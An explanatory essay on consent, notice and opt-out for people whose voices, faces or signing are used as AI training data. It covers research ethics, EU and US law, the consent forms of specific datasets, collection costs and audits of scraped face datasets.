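# Consent and Notice for People Recorded as AI Training Data

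## How people's recordings become training data, and what consent requires

Machine-learning systems that transcribe speech, imitate voices, recognise faces or translate sign language learn from recordings of people. Developers gather these recordings into datasets and use them to train a model, which means adjusting its millions or billions of numerical parameters until its output fits the examples. Some of the people recorded signed a form that described this use. Others saw a line in a privacy policy or heard an announcement at the start of a call, and many never learned that the dataset existed. Consent gives people a say in how their recordings are used, whereas notice at most tells them about the use. Research ethics, contract law and data protection law each treat the two slightly differently.

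### From the microphone to the product

In an invented but ordinary case, a woman answers an advertisement and reads 300 sentences into a phone app for a company that sells speech data. Her phone holds the only copy for a few seconds, until the app uploads the audio to the company, which usually stores it on servers rented from a cloud provider. Contractors receive the files, transcribe them and tag them with her age range, sex and accent. The company replaces her name with a speaker number and keeps the list that links the two. If she later withdraws her consent, that list may be the only practical way to find her recordings.

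Next the company combines her sentences with those of several thousand other speakers and licenses copies to developers. Each developer has her recordings but not her name, and she does not know who the developers are. If the company releases the dataset publicly instead, the hosting platform and everyone who downloads it have copies. During training, the developer's software converts the audio into numbers, the model predicts the words (or, in a voice generator, the sound), and the software adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the error. This process repeats many millions of times.

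The finished model contains no audio files, but some of its training data may be recoverable from it. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which researchers extracted almost identical copies of training pictures from the image generators Stable Diffusion and Imagen. The developer builds the model into a product, such as dictation software, or sells access to other firms that do. By this stage several organisations hold the recording or something derived from it, and the speaker has dealt with only one of them.

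Her case is simple in one respect, because she made the recording herself and knew where it was going. Material from the web involves several parties from the start. Hong and colleagues, writing about pictures, distinguish the person in the picture from the copyright owner (often the photographer), the uploader and the website operator. The same division applies to a wedding video or a podcast. A guest whose voice is recorded may not own the copyright or have uploaded the file, and may not know that it is online.

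### Four routes into a dataset

People enter datasets by four routes, which differ in what the recorded person knew and when.

The woman with the app took the signed-form route, in which someone makes the recording for the dataset and asks for consent first. University laboratories that record conversations or sign language work this way, as do commercial vendors that pay speakers by the hour. The forms vary greatly in quality, but they all concern the dataset.

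In the reuse route, someone makes a recording for another purpose, and its holder later uses it as training data or passes it to someone who does. For example, an actor records an audiobook, an interpreter works at a conference, or a patient talks to a doctor for a memory study. These people may well have signed something, but it may not cover a use that nobody had in mind at the time.

In the notice-only route, people learn of the recording or the training, but no one asks them to agree. The notice may be a recorded message on a customer-service line, a sign on a door, an icon in a video meeting or revised terms. People can often leave, but they may have to give up the phone call or miss the meeting.

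Scraping is automated copying from websites, and nobody contacts the recorded person. DataComp CommonPool, the image dataset that Hong and colleagues examined, is one example. Its makers used snapshots from 2014 to 2022 in the archive of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies large parts of the web. They extracted the addresses of images and the short descriptions attached to them, downloaded the images, filtered out some of the offensive material and removed duplicates. They then published a table of 12.8 billion links with captions, along with a script that downloads the pictures, so each new user scrapes the web again. The makers intended the dataset for academic research, but they released the table under a licence that permits commercial use. Some speech datasets drawn from online video also provide a list of links and time codes instead of the files.

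A recording can move from one route to another, and some cases don't fit neatly into one. Volunteers for LibriVox read out-of-copyright books aloud and place the recordings in the public domain. In 2015 researchers used about a thousand hours of these recordings to make LibriSpeech, which became a standard dataset for speech recognition. The volunteers had permitted any use, though most presumably had listeners in mind. Their permission was legally valid but not well informed, which is a defect by the standards of research ethics.

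### What informed consent consists of

The Belmont Report of 1979 is the usual source for the parts of informed consent. A US national commission wrote it after the exposure of the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors had left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The commission divided consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness, and derived it from respect for persons, the principle that people should decide for themselves what happens to them.

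The information condition requires researchers to explain the procedure, its purpose, its risks and expected benefits, and any alternatives, and to offer a chance to ask questions and to withdraw. For a voice recording, a fair account would have to include the kinds of model the audio may train, whether any of them could imitate the speaker, who will receive copies, and what can and cannot be deleted. Comprehension is a separate condition because a person can read a complete form and still misunderstand it. The commission made researchers responsible for ensuring that people had understood, and thought a short test might sometimes be appropriate. Voluntariness rules out coercion, which the commission described as a threat of harm, and undue influence, which includes excessive or improper rewards. A speaker who reads sentences for a modest fee can agree voluntarily, but an employee who gets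 the form from their manager is less free to refuse.

Later checklists mostly elaborate on these parts. Signly, a sign-language technology company, wrote *Elements of valid informed consent* (2024) with AI training in mind. It lists eleven elements. Four concern information, including the person's preferred language and possible future uses. Only two, competence and the opportunity to ask questions, directly concern understanding. The list also includes a verifiable record of the consent and periodic renewal when the use goes on for years, neither of which corresponds to any of the three parts.

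Renewing consent is meant to solve the hardest problem for training data, which is that the person asking often cannot say what the recording will eventually be used for. *Guidance for Informed Consent in the Context of Artificial Intelligence* (Cambon-Thomsen, Chassang and colleagues, 2024), from a working group on data for AI research, addresses the same problem in health and genetic studies. It favours combining broad consent, meaning agreement to a wide class of future uses, with dynamic consent, in which researchers keep in touch and offer participants new choices as the uses change. According to the guidance, this works only if participants get enough information to understand the various purposes. It also works only while someone can still reach the participants, which the speaker's developers cannot do.

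### Notice, opt-out and release

Consent, notice and opt-out can be distinguished by what happens if the person does nothing. If consent is required, the recording stays out of the dataset. Under notice, the recording is used, but the person has had a chance to find out. Under an opt-out, the recording is also used unless the person objects, though they may not have been told that they can.

An opt-out system can be carefully designed. According to Cambon-Thomsen and colleagues, French law has relied more heavily since 2021 on non-opposition, which allows research unless the patient objects, for some genetic research on samples that patients gave during treatment. Researchers still need consent to study inherited traits, where the results may matter to relatives, and ethics approval for the research programme. A health system can at least notify its patients by letter.

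Opt-outs from scraped datasets are much weaker. Hong and colleagues note that people must first discover that they are in the dataset, then find and remove the material themselves. The platform that hosts CommonPool offers a search tool to help them. Websites can also post a file, robots.txt, that asks automated crawlers to stay away, and since 2023 many have made theirs more restrictive toward AI developers. CommonPool's snapshots end in 2022, before many sites had done so, and a developer of the download script told the researchers that it did not check sites' current files. The script would therefore still have downloaded pictures from a website that had objected in 2024. Robots.txt also records only the wishes of the website's operator, who may not know what the people in the pictures want.

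Models, actors and interviewees routinely sign releases, which permit the use of their voice or likeness. One document can serve as both a release and a consent form, but a release is a contract term that protects the producer from later claims, often in exchange for payment. It usually binds signers even if they only skimmed it, and many releases are irrevocable and cover media not yet invented. A speaker can therefore sign a valid release without giving informed consent in the Belmont sense. California and New York have narrowed this gap for digital replicas (synthetic voices or images that imitate an identifiable person) by making certain vague clauses unenforceable.

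### European law

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), the GDPR, covers recordings from which someone could identify the speaker, and requires anyone who processes them to have one of six legal bases, such as consent. Under Article 4(11), consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person must express it by a statement or a clear action, as Thomas Helbing's *Consent (Article 4(11) GDPR)* explains. Silence does not count as consent, nor does a box the company ticked in advance.

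Under Article 7, an organisation that relies on consent must be able to prove that the person agreed. If it asks for consent within a longer document, the request must be in plain language and stand apart from the rest. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, which ISW Legal's *Conditions for consent* lists among the essentials. Withdrawal does not make the organisation's earlier use of the recording unlawful, and the article does not settle what happens to a model the organisation trained on it before then.

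Of the GDPR's requirements for consent, the one that most limits later reuse is that consent be "specific". Thomas Helbing's *Consent (Article 6(1)(a) GDPR)* treats blanket agreement to every conceivable use as invalid and calls for a separate choice for each purpose. This is close to tiered consent, in which a speaker can accept speech recognition but refuse voice cloning. In an example from European Commission guidance, a person who agrees to the use of their data for a competition has not agreed to any other use. The guidance also describes a film service that asks for customers' political beliefs as though it needed them to supply the films. The Commission calls this "tied consent" and does not regard it as free. Consent for scientific research can be broader, since the GDPR's preamble accepts consent to whole areas of research whose exact purposes are not yet clear.

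A company can avoid most of this by choosing another legal basis. Article 6(1)(f) allows processing that is necessary for the "legitimate interests" of the company or a third party, unless the interests or fundamental rights of the people concerned outweigh them. In December 2024, at the Irish authority's request, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, considered how this applies to AI. The board confirmed that legitimate interests can in general support developing and using AI models, as IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* reports, and it set out a three-step test. Euronews (2024) described the result as a framework for working without explicit consent.

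For speech, the test has roughly three steps. The company first names its interest, such as better recognition of regional accents. It then shows that it needs these recordings, and that a smaller set, or one from paid volunteers, would not work. Finally, it weighs its interest against the speakers' rights. For this step, Velli (2024) notes that regulators should consider how the processing affects the people concerned, among other factors, and the board also counts their reasonable expectations. The result would differ between a lecturer who posted a talk for anyone to watch and a caller to a medical helpline. The company does the weighing itself, and a regulator or court may check it afterwards.

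Under the GDPR, a company that relies on legitimate interests instead of consent must still inform the people recorded. If it did not get the data from them and contacting each one would take disproportionate effort, a public statement can be enough, so people in scraped datasets may never see the notice. People can also object under Article 21 on grounds relating to their own situation, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. Stricter conditions apply when a company computes a voiceprint, a set of measurements that can identify the speaker, for the purpose of identification, because the GDPR counts this as biometric data, for which legitimate interests alone are not enough.

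The EU may soon add a rule on AI training to the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), a package of amendments to EU data laws, proposed a new Article 88c. According to Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus*, the article would let developers rely on legitimate interests to train, test and validate AI systems. Member states at first explicitly opposed it, as Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported in April 2026. But on 21 October 2026 their ambassadors agreed a negotiating position that includes the idea as Article 88bis. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German trade report, says this version would not require consent but would keep the weighing of interests and the right to object. It also reports that sensitive data would be tolerated only if included by accident, and that the company would have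 to delete it on discovery or, where deletion is not feasible, keep it out of the system's output.

Sources disagree about how much this would change. The privacy campaign group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that the text would make nearly any processing lawful in the context of AI, and objects that the listed safeguards would apply anyway. KIberblick points out that many developers already rely on legitimate interests, and that Article 6(1)(f) already includes the balancing of interests. On that account, the text mostly removes a legal doubt, and noyb overstates the change when it says "automatically". But noyb is right that the safeguards add little, and under either reading nobody asks the recorded person for consent.

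Another clause, which could matter as much for voices, would stop treating data without names as personal data when the recipient cannot identify the people behind them. A speech dataset with numbered speakers might qualify, unless a voice is considered enough to identify the speaker.

None of this is law, and as of early December 2026 the GDPR's rules on consent and legitimate interests have not changed. Parliament has no position yet, and Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, counted more than 1,000 amendments proposed there. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament's position in February 2027, and negotiations on a final text can start only after that.

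### United States law

The United States has no general federal counterpart to the GDPR. Its main consent rule for research is the Common Rule, which grew out of the same reforms as the Belmont Report. About twenty federal departments and agencies share the rule, and it applies to research on human subjects that they conduct or fund. Some universities extend it to all their studies. An ethics committee, called an institutional review board, must normally approve the work. The consent form must open with the key facts, describe the purpose, risks and confidentiality of the study, and state that participation is voluntary. Since a revision that took effect in 2019, it must also tell participants whether researchers might remove identifiers from their data and reuse the data without asking again. In consent forms for speech recordings, this statement is often the only mention of later reuse,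 and it can be very short.

Most collection of recordings by companies falls outside the Common Rule because it is privately funded. A company improving its dictation software can also plausibly say that it is not doing research, which the rule defines as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. Publicly available online recordings generally do not count as private information, and the rule exempts secondary research on identifiable data that are publicly available. Even a federally funded team may fall outside the rule if it receives recordings without names and cannot readily work out who is speaking. A university can therefore collect speech under full review and share it with a company that has no obligations to the speakers under the rule.

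State law provides some protection, and the strictest of the older statutes is the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) of 2008. It applies to private companies, whatever their purpose. Before a company collects or obtains someone's voiceprint or a scan of their face or hand geometry, it must tell the person in writing that it is doing so, for what specific purpose, and how long it will keep the data, and it must obtain a written release. It must also publish a schedule for destroying the data and may not sell it. People can sue directly for $1,000 per negligent violation and $5,000 per reckless or intentional one. Since a 2024 amendment, repeated scans no longer multiply these damages.

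BIPA covers biometric measurements taken from a recording, not the recording itself. A company that stores a voice as ordinary audio may have no duties to the speaker under the Act until it computes something from the audio that could identify them, and courts have had to decide which systems do this. The release that the Act requires is also less demanding than informed consent, because the company need not explain risks or check that the person understood. An electronic signature is enough, and the Act expressly accepts a release that an employee signs as a condition of employment.

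## What a signed consent process involves

Teams that record people for a dataset usually do more than BIPA requires. They recruit people, explain the project, collect signatures, make the recordings, check them for private details, pay the participants, release the dataset publicly and deal with anyone who withdraws.

### From recruitment to withdrawal

Many teams leave recruitment to someone closer to the participants. *AfriVoices-KE* (Wanzare, Amol and colleagues, 2026) describes the collection of about 3,000 hours of speech in five Kenyan languages. The team found most of its roughly 4,700 speakers through local mobilisers, often community leaders, and set quotas for age, sex and region. Many people were wary at first of giving the ID and phone numbers that the team needed to pay them, and some doubted the project's intentions. A trusted go-between helps with such doubts but is also harder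 to refuse than a stranger. For languages such as Maasai and Somali, the team paid coordinators 700 shillings (a little over $5) for each recruit who completed an hour of validated speech, which gave the coordinators a reason to talk people out of stopping.

The participant then gets an explanation, most often on an information sheet of a page or two, though it can also be given face to face in a signed language. For *JSL-DC* (2026), Takaki, Ando and colleagues recorded Deaf people who use Japanese Sign Language every day. A Deaf member of the team met the participants and used that language to explain the procedure and the risks of publishing their faces, and to ask for their consent. Google researchers also worked through Deaf intermediaries for the dataset described in *FSboard* (2024), by Georg, Tanzer and colleagues, which covers American Sign Language (ASL) fingerspelling, in which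 signers spell words letter by letter. The Deaf Professional Arts Network, a non-profit whose staff mainly use ASL, recruited the 147 signers and obtained their consent.

People record their agreement by ticking boxes and signing, or by tapping a screen. The Kenyan speakers attended a briefing where they could ask questions, and then had to accept the terms before they could create a profile in the app. On some websites, taking part counts as agreement.

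The recording task affects how much people reveal. The signers in Georg and colleagues' project spelled out randomly generated names, addresses and phone numbers, so nobody disclosed their own. Meta wanted natural conversation, which carries more risk of disclosure. For *Seamless Interaction*, Agrawal, Akinyemi and colleagues (2025) recorded more than 4,000 people in pairs in ten US cities, with prompts such as a time when someone had criticised them unfairly. Professional actors improvised scenes that would have been too uncomfortable for untrained volunteers. A moderator attended every session, steered people away from full names, addresses and sensitive topics, and marked any slips for removal.

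Researchers then check the finished recordings for sensitive material. Agrawal and colleagues had more than 14,000 hours of raw footage, too much to watch in full. Reviewers sampled 30-second clips, while one AI model read the transcripts and another analysed the video. If the reviewers or either model flagged sensitive material, the team removed that conversation. It removed several hundred hours in total. Both models made some mistakes when the team compared them with human reviewers, so private details may remain.

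Teams pay a lump sum, an hourly rate or a rate per item, and the choice affects how freely someone can stop. Takaki and colleagues offered 75,000 yen for 5,400 signs, which took 8.7 hours on average, and paid anyone who stopped early in proportion to the amount they had recorded. Wanzare and colleagues paid 2,000 shillings (about $16) for each hour of audio that passed review. In their pilot trials, an hour of raw audio contained about 350 read sentences, but an hour of approved speech required 800 to 1,000, so someone reading from a script may have had to record for more than two hours to earn the fee.

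Finally, the team uploads the dataset to a site such as GitHub or Hugging Face, sometimes behind an application form. The team can delete a participant's recordings on request before the upload, but afterwards it can delete only its own copies, not those that others have downloaded.

### One form, clause by clause

*SIGMA-ASL* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes the study's entire information sheet and consent form. The team, mostly at Shandong University in China, recorded 20 people performing 160 ASL signs, using a camera that also measures depth, a radar unit and a motion sensor on each wrist. The document is short and in several places unusually frank. Each clause relates to at least one of the Belmont Report's three conditions.

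The sheet opens with the purpose of the study: to collect a large sign-language dataset for academic research that will improve recognition and translation. A reader can infer that software will learn from the recordings, but the sheet and form contain no mention of AI, machine learning or training. They also don't cover other ways a model might use such footage, such as generating a video of the participant making signs they never made.

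The second clause, on why the person was invited, gives only the eligibility rule, that they are an adult who can take part safely. All 20 participants were hearing beginners who practised the signs from reference videos before the sessions. This affects what the study can achieve, as the clause on benefits shows.

The third clause covers voluntariness and withdrawal. People may refuse, or leave at any time without giving a reason. If they leave before public release, the researchers will delete their data. The researchers warn that after release they cannot remove the data from all public copies. This is honest, but the sheet gives no release date, so participants cannot tell how long they have to reconsider. The researchers also do not commit to deleting their own copy after release, although they could.

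The same clause contains no assurance for people who may feel unable to refuse. The participants were aged 20 to 30 and the laboratory belongs to a university, so some may have been students there. *A Multimodal Dataset of Student Oral Presentations with Sensors and Evaluation Data* (Becerra, Cobos and Daza, 2026) describes recordings of 65 students giving presentations for courses in Madrid. The researchers told the students that refusing would not affect their grades. They also used tiered consent, which let each student accept or refuse particular sensors and, separately, audio and video recording. Their withdrawal terms are weaker, because the team reviews each request and decides what to remove while keeping the dataset coherent. If consent is the university's legal basis, this discretion is in tension with the GDPR's rule on easy withdrawal.

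Under the fourth clause of Xiao and colleagues' consent sheet, participants sit facing the camera and radar and perform 160 words on two different days, repeating each word at least 11 times in 30 seconds. The sheet does not include the total time, which would be more useful than the number of repetitions to someone deciding whether to take part. The recording windows add up to 2 hours 40 minutes, but the paper reports that each person contributed more than 16 hours. Practice, preparation and repeated takes may account for much of the difference.

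The fifth clause lists the data, including video of the face, and participants accept all of it by ticking one box on the form. The researchers promote radar and wrist sensors as better for privacy because they do not capture faces, but participants could not agree to those sensors and refuse the video. By ticking the box, participants also confirm that they understand "the potential for information extraction", which is not explained on the sheet.

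The clauses on public release and risk are the strongest part of the document. The researchers state that they will publish videos with identifiable faces for non-commercial academic research, that people anywhere in the world may download them, that others may recognise the participant, and that misuse is possible and beyond their control. Few people who read this would still think the recordings would stay in the laboratory. However, the warning includes no concrete examples of misuse, such as a face swap or a face-recognition company adding the videos to its database.

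Two boxes on the form could weaken the warning. Participants confirm in one that published results will not disclose their name, and in the other that the team will keep their personal information in locked facilities or behind strong passwords with two-factor authentication. Both may be true of names and contact details, but a hurried reader could conclude that the videos are protected too, even though anyone will be able to download them.

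The researchers write that there is "no direct monetary or material benefit" for the participant, but according to the paper, each person received about $50. Ethics committees commonly treat payment as compensation for time rather than as a benefit, which may explain the wording, but a participant would not know that convention. The form does not mention the payment, so someone who wants to stop halfway cannot learn from it what they would lose. At about $3 an hour, the fee is too small to be undue influence, but it raises a question of fairness.

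The researchers tell participants in the same clause that their work will help the deaf community. They concede in the paper that the recordings mostly show imitated signing, which differs from how Deaf people sign among themselves. Takaki and colleagues expect systems trained on novices to perform worse with native signers, so they recorded only Deaf signers. The benefit to deaf people is therefore less certain than the sheet suggests.

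The form has a dozen boxes, and in most of them participants confirm that they know or understand something. They explicitly consent only to the recording and to the team keeping their contact details for future studies. For public release, the most consequential step, they confirm only that they "understand" it will happen. Their signature presumably covers this, but under the GDPR's standard of specific and unambiguous agreement, public release would deserve its own box. Participants also confirm that they have received a full explanation and had a chance to ask questions, but nothing on the form tests whether they understood.

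### Who may use the recordings, and for what

Xiao and colleagues limit their dataset to non-commercial academic research. Companies usually ask for more. The chipmaker NVIDIA runs a website called Signs, where people contribute videos of themselves for a public ASL dictionary. The introduction to its terms emphasises helping hearing parents communicate with their deaf children. Further down, the terms also give NVIDIA permanent, worldwide rights to train its AI models on the videos, use them to promote and market its products, and share them with its partners and customers. NVIDIA asks contributors for their age range, gender and race or ethnicity. If they leave these out, the videos receive estimated labels, so contributors can avoid being labelled only by not taking part.

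NVIDIA's terms are better than Xiao and colleagues' form in one respect, because they disclose that the videos will train commercial AI. Few people will read carefully enough to notice, because the rest is dense legal text. Contributors agree to settle disputes by private arbitration under Delaware law and give up the right to join a class action, unless they mail a letter to NVIDIA in California within 30 days. The terms also exclude damages as far as the law allows, and they do not mention payment. NVIDIA titles one part "Photo and Video Release", and the terms as a whole are closer to a release than to informed consent. Voluntariness is the easiest condition for NVIDIA to meet, because nobody is under much pressure to contribute to a website.

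People may agree to commercial AI training without learning much about what will be done with their recordings. *PicturePerfect* (Dhingra, Savani and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset built at Qualcomm for software that replaces an unflattering face in a photograph with a better one of the same person. Crowd workers filmed themselves making expressions such as smiling or looking shocked, and signed forms that allowed research and commercial use of their video and audio, including AI training. The team extracted 25,000 pictures with a neutral expression, showing 6,724 people, and used an animation model to generate 20 new expressions for each picture. The great majority of the roughly 500,000 images are therefore digital replicas, which show real people making faces they did not make in the video. The team plans to release the dataset publicly. Someone who agreed to AI training may not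 have expected it to include invented pictures of themselves.

Three of the teams chose an open licence, Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 (CC BY 4.0), which lets anyone copy, adapt and sell the material if they credit its makers. All three attached limits. Takaki and colleagues stress that users must not harm participants' honour or reputation, Georg and colleagues ask users not to make deepfakes or try to identify the signers, and Wanzare and colleagues prohibit surveillance, discrimination and exploitation. The licence itself allows use for any purpose, so these limits depend largely on users' good faith and on other laws. The licence also covers copyright but not privacy or publicity rights, so a signer may still have a claim under national law against someone who complied with it. The Kenyan team asks users to fill in a request form, which gives it a list of people who hold copies.

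| Collection | Stated purpose | Who may use it | Payment | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA-ASL, Xiao and colleagues | Sign recognition and translation research | Anyone, for non-commercial academic research | About $50 for over 16 hours | Deletion before public release |
| Signs, NVIDIA | ASL dictionary; NVIDIA's own research, products and marketing | The public, NVIDIA, its partners and customers, with commercial use | None mentioned | Removal from future versions |
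| JSL-DC, Takaki and colleagues | Sign recognition for learning tools | Anyone, including companies, under CC BY 4.0 | 75,000 yen for 5,400 signs, or a proportional share | Removal from the team's servers at any time, by signed form |
| PicturePerfect, Dhingra and colleagues | Replacing faces in photographs | Research and commercial use; public release planned | Paid, amount not given | Request by email at any time |
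| Seamless Interaction, Agrawal and colleagues | Models of face-to-face conversation, including avatars | Public download | Paid, amount not given | No term in the account of consent |
| AfriVoices-KE, Wanzare and colleagues | Speech recognition and synthesis in Kenyan languages | CC BY 4.0 after a request, with a ban on surveillance | About $16 per validated hour | No term reported |
| FSboard, Georg and colleagues | Text entry on phones by fingerspelling | Anyone, under CC BY 4.0 | About $300 for 1,000 phrases (8 to 12 hours) | No term in the account of consent |

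Participants may have had a withdrawal term even where the table lists none, because dataset papers often summarise consent in a sentence or two. Wanzare and colleagues, for example, write that they explained "participant rights" but don't list them. The withdrawal terms that do appear differ in how much the participant has to do. NVIDIA requires the ID that it issued after the contribution. Dhingra and colleagues put their contact address on the dataset's release page, so a crowd worker would first have to find that page. Takaki and colleagues gave each participant a withdrawal form at the start.

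### A benchmark built around consent

Sony AI built an image dataset called FHIBE to apply the recommended practices for consent, privacy and pay together. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset, which contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. It is a benchmark for testing whether finished models perform differently for people of different ages, skin tones and ancestries. Of 27 earlier datasets that the team examined, most came from the web and only four mentioned consent.

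The team designed its consent forms to meet the GDPR and other data protection laws, and used them to explain how it would use and disclose the pictures, how it would process biometric and sensitive data, and what rights participants had. Participants described their own age, pronouns and ancestry, so they knew what information would accompany their picture. Xiang and colleagues object to guessing these details from the image, as happens with NVIDIA contributors who leave the questions blank. They argue that wrong guesses can hurt people and that the practice can entrench stereotypes.

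Participants could also submit photographs they already had, some dating from 2011. This helps with consent, because they could look at the exact picture before handing it over. The team used an image generator to paint over bystanders and stray details such as number plates, then checked every picture by hand. Anyone who uses the dataset must agree not to try to identify the people in it.

A participant may withdraw at any time and keep the payment. The team then tries to replace the missing pictures with similar ones, so that the benchmark keeps its size and diversity. This addresses the concern about coherence that led Becerra and colleagues to reserve the right to review withdrawal requests. Replacing pictures requires a budget, though, and does not change copies that users have already downloaded.

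The team required its contractors to pay at least the local minimum wage, and the median payment to the people in the pictures was 12 times that. This is less generous than it sounds, because more than 70 per cent of the images come from lower-middle-income countries, where the minimum wage is often low, and a participant who sends in half a dozen photographs may not spend long on the task. For the same reasons, the payment is unlikely to have unduly influenced people to take part.

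Three contractors supplied 28,703 images for about $308,500, or $10.75 each, and the team kept just over a third of them for the first release. Quality checks, legal work and a data platform cost about $450,000 more. The total was roughly $73 per published image, excluding the time of 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project at least part-time over two to three years.

### The objection from scale

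Critics of consent-based collection argue that it cannot supply the quantities that modern models need, and Xiang and colleagues' figures support them. At $10.75 an image, matching the 12.8 billion entries in the scraped CommonPool would cost about $138 billion. Many of CommonPool's pictures show no people whose consent would be needed, but even a small fraction of that sum is more than a research group could pay. Quality is also a problem, because people who photograph themselves for a project tend to stand close to the camera and in the middle of the frame. Xiang and colleagues found that models scored better on FHIBE than on scraped test sets for many tasks, probably because its pictures were easier.

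They built a test set, which can be useful with 10,000 images, and do not claim to have shown that consent can work at the scale of training. They call for research into ethical methods that could reach that scale, and they hope later projects will save money by starting from their work. More than half of their spending was a fixed cost, so a larger collection could have cost less per image.

At the rate Wanzare and colleagues paid Kenyan speakers, 3,000 hours of speech cost about $48,000 in fees, with recruitment, checking and transcription on top. LibriSpeech is a third of that size. OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, released in 2022, was trained on about 680,000 hours of audio, mostly from the web. At the Kenyan rate, speakers' fees for that many hours would be about $11 million, which a large developer could afford. Finding the speakers would be harder. The Kenyan contributors averaged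 less than 40 minutes each, and at that average Whisper's training set would need about a million people. For languages such as Maasai, the web has too little speech to scrape, so asking people is the practical way to get it.

Consented datasets also tend to supplement scraped ones. Georg and colleagues used a model first trained on captioned YouTube videos to correct the timings of their fingerspelling videos, which a faulty app had made unreliable. Dhingra and colleagues tested their software partly on VoxCeleb, a collection of interviews taken from YouTube. They also expanded a consented dataset twentyfold by generating new expressions, which is one way to address the shortage, but only if the people recorded agreed to it. On this evidence, the objection holds for general-purpose models of images and speech. It is much weaker for benchmarks, specialised tools and languages with few recordings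 online, where teams with ordinary research budgets have already done the work with consent.

### Gaps that recur

Neither Xiao and colleagues' form nor NVIDIA's terms describe what a model could do with a participant's likeness. The same omission would matter more in the Kenyan project's terms or Meta's, if either has it. The Kenyan team intends its recordings for speech synthesis as well as recognition, and Meta's researchers used their footage to train models that animate avatars. A sentence such as "someone could use these recordings to make a copy of your voice" would fit on any of these forms.

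The withdrawal terms in the table cover recordings, but none covers a model already trained on them. The terms are also weak on duration. NVIDIA's rights are perpetual, and Xiao and colleagues set no date for asking participants again, although Signly's checklist recommends renewing consent periodically. Participants who tick the last box let the researchers contact them about related studies, and the researchers could use the same address to ask about a new use of the old recordings. Apart from the students in Madrid, people mostly had to accept every use and every recipient or stay out.

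Even a perfect consent form, once signed, records only its wording, a name and a date. It does not record who explained the terms, in which language, how long the explanation took, what the person asked, or whether they felt able to refuse the person asking for consent. An ethics committee that approves the text in advance does not learn these things either. In the Kenyan app, the record would have been the same whether a speaker read every term or scrolled to the button. Interviews and experiments are needed to find out what people understood.

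Researchers can document more of the process than they usually do. Takaki and colleagues report who explained the study, what language they used, and which risks they covered. They also report finding participants through other participants, so some may have joined to oblige a friend. Four people stopped before the end and received their share of the money, which is better evidence that people were free to leave than a ticked box.

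## Audits of datasets whose subjects were not asked

Researchers who scrape the web cannot document a consent process as Takaki and colleagues did, because they never spoke to the people in their data. Most of what outsiders know about scraped datasets comes from audits, in which researchers examine a dataset, often one they did not build.

### How an audit works

Auditors usually start with the documentation: the paper, the website and the licence. *TEDI* (Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues, 2025) turns this stage into a checklist of 143 points, including whether the documents mention that the people recorded gave consent. The auditor answers "yes", "yes" with evidence, "no" or "not applicable". A "yes" or "no" shows only whether the makers wrote about consent, not whether they obtained it.

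Auditors next examine the dataset's contents. Because nobody can look through millions of files, they draw a random sample, run software that flags faces, names or identity numbers, and check the flagged items by eye. They also trace items to their source to learn who posted them and on what terms, and look for any documentation that the recorded person agreed.

*Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) traces permission for two audiobook voices in a Central Kurdish dataset. The dataset's makers thank the writer of one book for the text and its narrator for her voice, so the chain of permission is complete. For the other book, they thank the narrator but name no writer or publisher, though permission may exist without appearing in the paper. Even for the first book, one sentence of thanks does not show which uses of her voice the narrator accepted.

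Audits can often trace consent only as far as an intermediary. *CANDOR* (2026) combines 61 existing collections for research on dysarthria, a disorder that makes speech slurred or weak. Its makers hold individual consent records for only a small subset. For the rest, they have documents about each collection as a whole, and they state that they cannot establish consent for every participant. All the speakers may have signed consent forms that are held elsewhere.

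### Faces, from photo shoots to web searches

*About Face* (Raji and Fried, 2021) surveyed 133 face datasets from 1976 to 2019, which together hold 145 million images of 17.7 million people. Early dataset makers recruited models, hired photographers and controlled the lighting. The US Department of Defense and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) funded FERET with $6.5 million, and photographers took 14,126 pictures of 1,199 people for it in 15 sessions between 1993 and 1996. Papers from this period often mention informed consent. The makers of a 2000 government benchmark reported that their subjects were unpaid volunteers who had been told its purpose and had consented.

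Face recognition software trained on studio portraits failed when the light changed or someone put on a scarf. In 2007 Labeled Faces in the Wild collected more than 13,000 varied pictures from the web, and many others copied the method. In 2014 Facebook came close to human accuracy with DeepFace, which it trained on four million of its users' pictures, and researchers concluded that they needed millions of images too. The average dataset grew from about 2,000 images before 1996 to 2.6 million after 2014. Some teams took faces from cameras in a café or on a campus. Another team searched Google Images for words such as "baby" and "kid" to add children to a mostly adult dataset. Raji and Fried conclude that obtaining consent became unmanageable at this scale.

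A single NIST test collection accounts for 14.4 million of the 17.7 million people in the survey, or about four-fifths. Government datasets have drawn on visa photographs and police mugshots, so a large share of these people may have been included through the reuse of official pictures rather than scraping. Visa applicants have even less choice about being photographed than people on a photo-sharing site.

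### Three datasets and how people found out

In 2016, Microsoft researchers published MS-Celeb-1M, a dataset of about 10 million pictures of 100,000 people, found through web searches. As well as celebrities, it included journalists, academics and writers, some of whom criticised surveillance in their work. Several learned of it from the Financial Times in April 2019. Microsoft took the dataset offline that June.

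MegaFace came from the University of Washington, also in 2016, and grew to more than four million pictures of about 672,000 people. The researchers took the faces from a collection of 100 million items published by Yahoo, which then owned the photo site Flickr. The items came from Flickr users who had chosen Creative Commons licences. In October 2019 the New York Times traced some of the faces to families. One mother in Illinois had joined Flickr in 2005 and posted pictures of her young children, who were teenagers or adults by the time a reporter told them about the dataset. The university later stopped distributing it.

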